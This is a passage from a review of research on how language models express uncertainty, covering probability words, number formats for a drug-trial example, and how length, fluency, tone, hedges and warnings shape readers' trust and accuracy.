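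The models did worse on statements they could judge as true or false. Six of the best-performing models rated the same phrases an average of 7 points lower in false statements than in true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. This bias can also affect what a model writes. In June 2024, the team had ChatGPT write headlines for two similar passages in which scientists considered something "probable". Its headline began "Scientists Conclude" for the claim that human activity is the main cause of climate change, but it wrote "Study Suggests Possible Link" for the false claim that early vaccination increases the risk of autism.

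The second headline was closer to the truth about vaccines, but it gave readers a weaker version of the passage's claim. It is unclear how often this happens. The 2026 study of rewritten research findings, described earlier, found no meaningful link between models' assessments and how they changed a claim's certainty. But those assessments may be firmer for vaccines or capital cities than for new research.

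Newer models still differ from people on some words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number to each of 11 words and phrases, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older human studies. The models' numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher for most other terms. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were together about 11 points higher than people's.

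The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%. A reader who sees "it is possible that the drug prevents the illness" might therefore think the drug almost certainly fails or has an even chance of working.

If models also use "unlikely" for higher probabilities than readers expect, "side effects are unlikely" will falsely reassure them. Petridis and colleagues warn of this, but they mostly asked models to interpret isolated words, and models may use those words differently in answers. They also found only weak evidence that the upward shift was larger for negative words than for positive ones. The human studies are decades old, so part of the difference may come from changes in how people use the words.

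Researchers tested whether models are consistent when they turn numbers into words and back. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the starting number and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano was off by 26.8 points, slightly worse than the average error of about 25 it would have had by always answering 50. Its answers were not random, though, and the problem came mainly from turning words back into numbers, not from its choice of words.

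Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how often models are right when they use a given probability phrase, which is a separate question from what the phrase means to the model. They built a table of 115 phrases and the probabilities people give them. They then prompted models to include such phrases in their answers and calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether an answer was correct.

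On science questions, GPT-4o's "sure" corresponded to a probability of 84%, close to the 83% for people. But its "almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people, and its "very likely" to 36%, compared with 85%. If those figures are right, a reader who takes GPT-4o's "very likely" in the ordinary sense will trust many wrong answers.

However, the individual figures are doubtful. The estimate for "likely" was 0%, which would mean that GPT-4o was almost always wrong when it used the word. More plausibly, GPT-4o used some phrases too rarely for a reliable estimate. The method also pulls similar phrases toward the same value, and it measures similarity by the short sequences they share. If these are sequences of letters, as seems likely for such short phrases, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar.

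The probabilities people assigned to the phrases predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where a right answer had more confident wording than a wrong one only about 41% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so readers who trusted the more confident answers would have done worse than readers who ignored the wording.

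### How context changes reliance on a phrase

Even if a phrase had a fixed meaning, people might act on it differently in different conversations. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

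In one experiment, each participant played with two AI agents. Both used the same moderately confident phrases, but one also used very confident phrases and the other also used doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the doubtful agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference was 20 percentage points. People apparently judged each phrase against the agent's usual way of speaking, so "pretty sure" sounded weak from an agent that often said it was "certain".

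So a developer can't determine the effect of a phrase by testing it alone. If a chatbot starts hedging more often, its "I think" may become more convincing even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Players did notice the difference between the agents overall. Only 39.8% wanted to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

Players also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people think of computers as good at calculation, an assumption that may not fit LLMs.

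Friendly greetings, such as "I'm happy to help!", had a much smaller effect. They made the agent seem much warmer but increased reliance by only 1.7 points on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance linked to how competent people thought the agent was. That is a correlation, and people already inclined to rely on the agent may have rated it as more competent.

The experiments hid the answers, which made the phrases unusually important. Readers can ordinarily also judge whether an answer is plausible, and someone who knows the capital of Estonia can judge an answer about it without the phrase "I'm certain." The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that context changes a phrase's effect than evidence of how large that change would be in a real conversation.

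### One result in five formats

Numbers leave less room for these differences, but the writer still has to choose which numbers to give. In the invented trial, 20 of 500 people on placebo and 10 of 500 on the drug fell ill, or 4% and 2%. Here are five ways to report that result:

| Format | Wording | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | "The drug cut the risk by 50%." | The benefit is large |
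| Absolute reduction | "The drug cut the risk by 2 percentage points." | The benefit is small |
| Number needed to treat | "One case was avoided for every 50 people treated." | Most people who take the drug gain nothing |
| Both risks | "4 in 100 fell ill on placebo and 2 in 100 on the drug." | The illness is uncommon, and the drug may make it rarer |
| Staying well | "96% stayed well on placebo and 98% on the drug." | The drug makes almost no difference |

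The relative reduction is the fall in risk divided by the starting risk, or (4 − 2)/4 = 50%. The absolute reduction is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, or 1/0.02 = 50. Among 50 people like those in the trial, about two would fall ill without the drug and one with it, while the other 48 would stay well either way.

The same relative reduction in risk can correspond to very different numbers needed to treat. If a drug halves a risk of 40%, five people have to take it to prevent one case. If it halves a risk of 4%, 50 people have to take it, and if it halves a risk of 0.4%, 500 do.

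The absolute reduction alone also doesn't show how large the change is relative to the starting risk. A fall from 60% to 58% and a fall from 4% to 2% are both 2 percentage points, but only the second halves the risk. Giving the risks before and after the change lets readers work out both the absolute and the relative reduction.

Counting the people who stayed well changes the relative figure as well as the tone. The rise from 96% to 98% is a relative increase of 2/96, or about 2%. Both "halved the risk of illness" and "made people 2% more likely to stay well" would therefore be accurate descriptions of the drug's effect in the trial.

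*Communicating study results to our patients* gives the example of surgery for a broken collarbone, which reduced by 79% the risk that the bone would fail to heal. Nine patients needed surgery to prevent one such failure. Those figures imply that the risk fell from about 14% to 3%. A patient who heard only "79%" could not know that about 86 in 100 people would heal without an operation.

Experiments support the concern about relative figures. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed studies of health professionals, policy makers and the public in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. They concluded that people may perceive a risk reduction as larger, and are more likely to be persuaded by it, when it is given in relative terms rather than in absolute terms or as a number needed to treat. They were uncertain whether relative figures help people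 make decisions that fit their own values, and warned that people could misinterpret them. Their literature search ended in October 2007, so the review excludes newer studies.

There is weaker evidence that stating a result as a gain rather than a loss changes how readers interpret it. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials with biomedical students and consumers. Neither the positive or negative framing nor the numerical format seemed to affect how well people understood the summaries. This suggests that switching from "2% fell ill" to "98% stayed well" won't by itself improve comprehension. It doesn't contradict the review's findings on relative risk, because people can understand two versions of a result equally well and still find one more persuasive.

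*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, recommends stating which people a number refers to and over what period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" is clearer than "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". For the invented trial, this means stating that the number refers to adults aged 40 to 60 over one year.

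We can reasonably infer from research on other texts that a chatbot's "50% lower risk" impresses readers as much as the same phrase does elsewhere. The size of the problem also depends on how often LLMs give a relative reduction without the underlying risks when users don't request a format. These experiments did not measure how often that happens.

### What the interval adds

None of the five formats shows that the drug might not work. The approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 1.06, shows this, but few people could turn those figures into a practical estimate.

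To make the interval easier to understand, take 1,000 people and assume that 40 would fall ill without the drug. A ratio of 0.24 would mean about 10 cases with the drug, a ratio of 0.50 would mean 20, and a ratio of 1.06 would mean about 42. The trial therefore fits anything from about 30 fewer cases per 1,000 people to about two more. (This treats the 4% risk without the drug as exact, although the trial only estimated that too.)

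The interval is harder to express as numbers needed to treat. At the favourable end, 33 people would have to take the drug to prevent one case. As the benefit shrinks, that number rises without limit, because no number of people is enough if the drug does nothing. The rest of the interval represents harm, reaching one extra case for about every 420 people treated at the far end. "One case avoided for every 50 people" sounds like a settled fact about the drug, but the trial's results are also consistent with no benefit.

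An answer could put all this in two sentences: "In a one-year trial of adults aged 40 to 60, 4 in 100 people on placebo and 2 in 100 on the drug fell ill. Only 30 people fell ill in total, so the difference could be due to chance, and the drug may not work." The second sentence is less detailed than the interval, but readers can understand it without knowing what a risk ratio is.

### What "80% sure" refers to

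A chatbot can also give a number for its confidence. "80% sure" is more precise than "likely", but readers may not know what the 80% describes. If a chatbot writes "I'm 80% sure that this drug prevents the illness", it could mean any of these:

- **The event.** Of every 100 people who take the drug, 80 will avoid the illness. This would be badly wrong for the invented trial, in which 98 in 100 did, and so did 96 in 100 on placebo.
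- **The evidence.** Given the research so far, there is an 80% chance that the drug has some preventive effect.
- **The model's answer.** There is an 80% chance that the answer is right, which is the sense that tests of calibration use.

A model's confidence that it has reported research correctly can differ from the certainty of the research itself, even when the report is correct. A model might be 99% sure that it has described a drug trial accurately while the trial leaves doubt about the drug. A reader who sees only "99% sure" could easily apply that confidence to the drug.

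Small changes in wording can help clarify the source of uncertainty. Research cited by Belem, Kelly and colleagues found that people connect "I am almost certain" mainly with the limits of the speaker's knowledge and "I believe it is almost certain" mainly with chance in the world. But when a chatbot says "I", it is unclear whether the model lacks information or researchers do. It is safer to attach each number to a specific claim, as in "2 in 100 people on the drug fell ill", and to explain separately how strong the evidence is. IPCC reports similarly give some findings both a likelihood and a level of confidence.

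Readers also notice how precise a number is. When Budescu and colleagues put narrower ranges beside the climate terms, people's own ranges narrowed too, from 32 to 19 points for "likely". A narrower range is useful if the writer has good reason for it. But models' confidence figures are often too high, as GPT-4o's were in the medical exam test described earlier, and stating them precisely doesn't make them more reliable.

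## How length, detail and fluency raise readers' confidence

Many chatbot answers contain neither a word such as "probably" nor a numerical confidence level. Readers then have to judge from the rest of the answer whether it is likely to be right, and they tend to trust answers that are long, detailed or pleasant to read. This is sometimes sensible, since an answer that cites two good trials deserves more trust than one that cites none. But if the same features make wrong answers equally convincing, readers become more confident without getting better at spotting errors.

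### The calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions along with a model's answers, usually with explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

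GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history. The team measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The team then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

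The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of readers' confidence in a model's answers and that of the model's own confidence. For example, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.104. When readers saw its default explanations, their error was 0.264, so the gap was 0.160.

The table also shows discrimination, which here means how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The "matched" columns show the results when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence.

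| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched | Discrimination: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 78% | 59% | 69% |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers of the default explanations mostly erred by overestimating the models. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.024, partly because GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were lower than its actual accuracy. But on both sets, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than other readers.

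Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The team chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, though, because a reader can overestimate every answer and still trust the right ones more.

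Developers have since replaced these early models with much more accurate ones. If readers' confidence stays the same while accuracy rises, they will overestimate the models' accuracy less, or even underestimate it. The remaining errors may not be easier to spot, though, since a better model may also write better explanations for its wrong answers.

### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of expressed confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

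Readers' confidence rose with the confidence of the wording, as one would hope, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. The evidence favored a difference in confidence between long and short explanations over no difference by a factor of 25, and the evidence that short explanations inspire more confidence than no explanation was even stronger.

The extra words did not help readers identify the right answers. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation at all, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference. (Both figures are low presumably because the team had assigned the tone without regard to whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" was often misleading.)

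Readers show the same weakness with human writing. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found longer peer reviews (researchers' assessments of each other's papers) more persuasive, even when the extra length added no information.

Suppose a chatbot says that the drug in the invented trial prevents the illness, and adds that researchers followed 1,000 adults for a year, gave half of them a placebo and included people aged 40 to 60. These details are true and make the answer look thorough, but it omits that only 30 people fell ill, which would reveal more about the uncertainty than all the other details combined. The length of an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader has learned about its reliability.

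Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overconfident explanations. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human ratings may encourage models to write them. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it, even if the model initially gave another answer a similar probability. The experiments didn't test either of these reasons.

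### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Matching narrowed the calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.137 to 0.071 for PaLM2 (see the matched columns in the table). For GPT-4o-mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model.

However, no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. The team simulated one afterwards by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "I am not sure" answers when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "I am sure" answers when it was above 75%, and "I am somewhat sure" answers in between. The team chose these cut-offs because they gave good results on the same data, so a new test would probably show a smaller improvement. Readers' calibration error for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.203 across all the cut-offs the team tried, about halfway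 between the default figure and the best one.

Readers may also have responded to the content of the explanations, not just their tone. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to write a short explanation of why it was unsure, it ended by saying that a different option was correct. That explanation would have given readers good reason to doubt the answer even without the words "I am not sure". However, an additional experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations in different tones, produced similar improvements.

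Better calibration did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but most lacked the knowledge to replace them with better ones. Outside an experiment, readers who doubt an answer could look it up, so the practical benefit depends on whether they do.

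### Detail and a plain tone

A reader can become more or less sure of a belief without changing sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) designed two measures to capture both changes of side and changes in confidence. They asked 304 Americans to rate claims from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%, read an AI response and rate the claims again. Participants could not choose 50%, so they had to lean one way.

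A belief switch is a move from one side of 50% to the other. Belief shift measures how far the rating moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it disputes it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and the AI disputes it. If the reader drops to 55%, the belief shift is −1 × (55 − 70) = 15 points, with no switch. If the reader drops to 40%, the shift is 30 points and the reader has switched.

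Half the claims were factual, and the AI was always right about these. The others were opinions from a Reddit forum, which the AI supported or opposed at random. Low-detail responses contained one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses had at least two of each. The team also varied the tone. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones used wording such as "undoubtedly", and "medium" ones were plain statements with neither.

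| Tone | Average belief shift (points) | Trials in which the reader moved away from the AI's position | How much readers felt the AI influenced them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

(The figure of 17.5% comes from the study's counts, because the percentage printed in the paper doesn't match them.)

Plain responses moved beliefs the most on average. They were also significantly more likely than hedged responses to make readers switch sides, while emphatic responses were not. A measured tone can therefore persuade more than an emphatic one, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because the team's reported tests compared plain and emphatic responses only with hedged ones.

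The plain tone is also the one chatbots use most. Wu and colleagues' model left out hedges unless they asked for them, so they used its ordinary output as the plain version. The earlier finding was that people relied on plain answers almost as often as on answers beginning "I'm certain", so removing every "undoubtedly" from a chatbot's answers might make them sound more modest without making them any less persuasive.

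In the team's analysis, more detail increased belief shift by about 3.7 points and made switching more likely. (The paper prints the same average shift, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which appears to be a mistake.) Detailed, plain answers moved people most, but detail and tone seemed to work separately, since the team found no significant interaction between them.

Much of this persuasion was beneficial. On the factual claims, the share of people on the correct side rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's response. Hedging those responses would have reduced the improvement. The more detailed responses also contained more sources and statistics, which are legitimate reasons to change one's mind.

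Detail is harmful when it supports a false claim. Wu and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. On the opinion statements, which had no correct side, agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%, so a reader's final view depended partly on which side the AI was assigned.

Counting only switches would have missed most of the AI's influence. Readers switched to the AI's side in 21% of trials, but in another 38% they moved towards its position without switching. Most of those readers already agreed with the AI and became surer. This is an important kind of error when evidence is uncertain, because someone who already thinks the invented drug probably works may become nearly certain after reading a confident answer, even though the drug's trial doesn't justify that certainty.

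After each response, readers had to say whether the AI supported or disputed the claim, and they got this wrong 9.8% of the time. Neither tone nor detail had a significant effect on these mistakes. Readers moved away from the AI's actual position in 75% of the trials where they had misread it, compared with 13% of the other trials.

Some readers who seemed to resist the AI had therefore misunderstood it. Readers moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of trials, but from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. On the factual claims, the AI answered a related question, and readers had to work out what its answer meant for the claim. They would have to do the same with an answer about the invented drug trial that stops at "the risk ratio was 0.50", and some could conclude that the drug had made things worse.

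### Fluency and conversational style

Readers may also trust an answer because it reads well. According to *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, people apply their habits with other people to computers that behave like humans. They take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence, and may mistake a well-expressed claim for a true one. This habit is reasonable with people to the extent that someone who explains a subject smoothly has usually studied it, but an LLM can write just as smoothly when it gets the details of a trial wrong.

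Penn State University's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar on conversational style. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question and received false information in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible.

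Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines lack human intuition. The university's account doesn't include the size of the effect, so a claim as implausible as the one about ginger could have gained credibility and still left most readers unconvinced. Because every answer was false, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational style makes readers worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones or just more trusting of both.

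*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm style led people to agree with more of a chatbot's incorrect answers. Access to fact-checking tools did not solve the problem, because some people always checked the answers and others never did. Similarly, in Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer.

Friendly greetings barely raised reliance in the trivia game described earlier, but a greeting is a much smaller change than a warm style throughout a conversation.

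Less fluent speech may also increase trust. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people tended to rate a voice agent as more competent and dependable when it hesitated with sounds such as "um" than when it spoke smoothly. The researchers had expected the opposite, since hesitation usually signals uncertainty or difficulty in producing speech. They suggest that the hesitant agent may have seemed better suited to the task because it appeared to reflect the state of the game in the experiment more closely.

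The experiment measured what people thought of a speaker, not whether they believed its claims, and written answers rarely contain an "um". Still, it gives good reason to doubt that smoother language always inspires more confidence. If hesitation can make an agent seem more competent, a developer could add it without improving the agent's judgment.

### Added authority and drama

A short phrase can also make a claim sound more authoritative or exciting. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) introduces FrameRef, a collection of claims that an AI rewrote in five styles. One version of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" attributed the claim to "a widely recognized authority on historical figures". In another, it was "widely acknowledged". Other versions used emotional, sensational or prestigious language, such as calling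 Vaughan a blues legend.

The team tested whether the rewriting affected people by asking 120 participants to judge 20 claims each without looking anything up. The test used 40 claims, half of them true, in the original wording and all five styles. Participants accepted 1,505 of the 2,400 claims they saw, although only 1,200 were true. Style significantly affected how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but its effect on true claims was not significant (p = 0.23).

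The evidence from De Lima and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that framing mainly affects the acceptance of false claims. One result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two differ little. The reported test also appears to treat all the judgments as independent, although each person made 20 of them and people differ in how readily they accept claims. Accounting for this could easily raise a p-value of 0.038 above the significance threshold.

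The pattern across styles is also unclear. People who said they knew a topic well accepted false claims more often than chance in the original wording as well as in the emotional and prestigious versions, but not when the claims were attributed to an authority. The results suggest that a few added words can influence judgments, but not which words matter. Participants read isolated sentences, so a chatbot's paragraph could have a larger or smaller effect.

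### Giving up on "I don't know"

For some questions, the best response is to suspend judgment, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when they can consult an AI. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and always let them decline to answer.

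The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. If its advice had been reliable, it would have been sensible to follow it and hard to criticise a fall in "I don't know" answers. Because the questions were chosen to make the AI fail, the accuracy figures don't estimate how often chatbots mislead people in general. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, though all those tested failed on one about a character's vehicle.

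The table shows the share of questions on which people suspended judgment. People in some groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prerecorded wrong answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
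| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated suspension of judgment in every version. This was true even when the advice appeared without a request, as AI summaries do in many search engines. (The researchers counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some people who gave up on "I don't know" may still have had doubts.)

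People with AI also felt much surer. In the second experiment, their confidence averaged 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. With money at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7. The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the groups with money at stake but understates the difference between the groups without it.

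Across the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions that they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Letting people win or lose money helped a little. In the third experiment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it was not. With AI available, payment raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspension, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

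Participants with AI generally made a sensible decision to answer, given what they believed. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above 50%, and these participants were about 74% confident on average. Their mistake was to be so confident. But they didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and many probably had good experiences with chatbots, so it would be too harsh to conclude that they stopped thinking. If the AI had usually been right, the same behaviour would have improved their scores, though nobody has tested whether suspension would fall as much in that case.

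These experiments compared people who could see AI advice with people who could not. No group saw the same advice in a less fluent or more hesitant form, so the experiments can't show whether the wording mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent answers lower the threshold at which people think they know enough, but a clumsy answer, or a wrong one from a friend, might have had the same effect. They also cite research showing that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. The participants' deference to the AI is striking by comparison, although most of them may have had no firm view of Agatha's hairstyle beforehand.

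The results matter for uncertain evidence because the right answer to whether the invented drug works is that nobody knows yet, and a chatbot's answer might make people feel they don't need to say so. But each film question had a correct answer that the participant didn't know, so the experiments don't show whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the research is unsettled.

### When wording makes little difference

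Some studies have found that wording affects people's first reaction but not how they respond to evidence. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw each statement in a negated form. Participants rated their agreement before and after reading three Reddit comments.

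People initially expressed more support for penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs when the statement was worded favourably. But the wording had no significant effect on how much the comments changed their opinions on any topic. For basic income, support fell by an average of 0.43 points after one version of the statement and 0.36 after the other. In several LLMs that the researchers used to simulate the participants, the wording did affect how much opinions changed, so a simulation might have led the researchers to the wrong conclusion about people.

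This is a useful but narrow limit on claims about framing. The researchers varied the statement that participants rated but not the comments they read, whereas the experiments on length, detail and conversational style changed the wording of the material itself. The comments also came from people on Reddit. Many participants didn't change their opinions at all, so there was little change for the wording to affect.

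Readers' prior beliefs also limit the effect of presentation. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found in *AI talking science* that a disclaimer about a chatbot's training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and that prior attitudes mattered more. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people with strong initial beliefs changed their views less, and differences in tone and detail had the most effect on people who started out unsure.

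De Lima and colleagues found the reverse for familiarity. The people who accepted false claims more often than chance were mainly those who said they knew the topic well, and they were also more confident in their mistakes. Both findings can be right, because someone may know a lot about blues guitarists and still be unsure where one of them was born. Such a reader has no firm belief about the birthplace to set against a persuasive answer, and may feel too knowledgeable to check it.

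## Whether stating uncertainty helps readers

If readers trust an answer too much because it sounds confident, the obvious remedy is to tell them it is uncertain. A chatbot can hedge with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", mark the doubtful parts of its answer, or show a general warning that AI makes mistakes. It can also leave out the doubtful parts instead.

Researchers judge these methods by four outcomes: trust, agreement, accuracy and checking. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, and accuracy is how often that answer is right. Checking means opening a source or searching the web.

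### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and readers accept every answer. A warning then makes them reject 10 answers. If they pick the 10 at random, they lose about eight right answers and avoid about two wrong ones, so they are worse off unless they look up what they rejected. If they reject nine wrong answers and one right one, the warning has helped a lot. Readers' agreement with the chatbot falls by the same amount in both cases, and their trust might too.

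Four experiments cover the four methods. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested marks inside answers. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting false content with hiding it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings. In this table, "unclear" means the study found no statistically significant difference from an ordinary answer.

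| Method | Trust | Agreement | Accuracy | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Less wish to use the AI | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
| "It's not clear, but..." | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shading on uncertain words | Unclear | Higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| A score for each reasoning step | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Lower |
| One score for the whole answer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
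| False content highlighted | Unclear | Not compared | Unclear | Unclear |
| False content removed or made vague | Higher | Not compared | Unclear | Unclear |
| Detailed warnings about AI (compared with a one-line disclaimer) | Lower | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the first-person hedge clearly made people more accurate.

### Hedges

Kim and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The team had adapted these answers from ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. A fourth group had no AI, but everyone could search the web.

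The AI was right on four of the eight questions. In two of the groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, which the team assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Own answer was right | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
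|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so these results don't show that a chatbot must say "I" for a hedge to work. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference between the two kinds of hedge was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system.

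One likely reason accuracy rose is that the hedges prompted people to check the AI's answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges could not have improved accuracy just by making people reject more answers, because they contained no information about which answers were wrong. The AI was right half the time, so rejecting more of its answers at random would have produced as many new mistakes as corrections.

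The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. The first-person group was about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and both figures are well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. (These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.)

Hedging reduced over-reliance on AI but did not eliminate it. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 64.7% correctly, while people who saw only unhedged AI answers got 33.0% right. The group shown first-person hedges got 43.6% right when the AI's wrong answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. People without AI did best overall, probably because they searched the web for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw no hedges.

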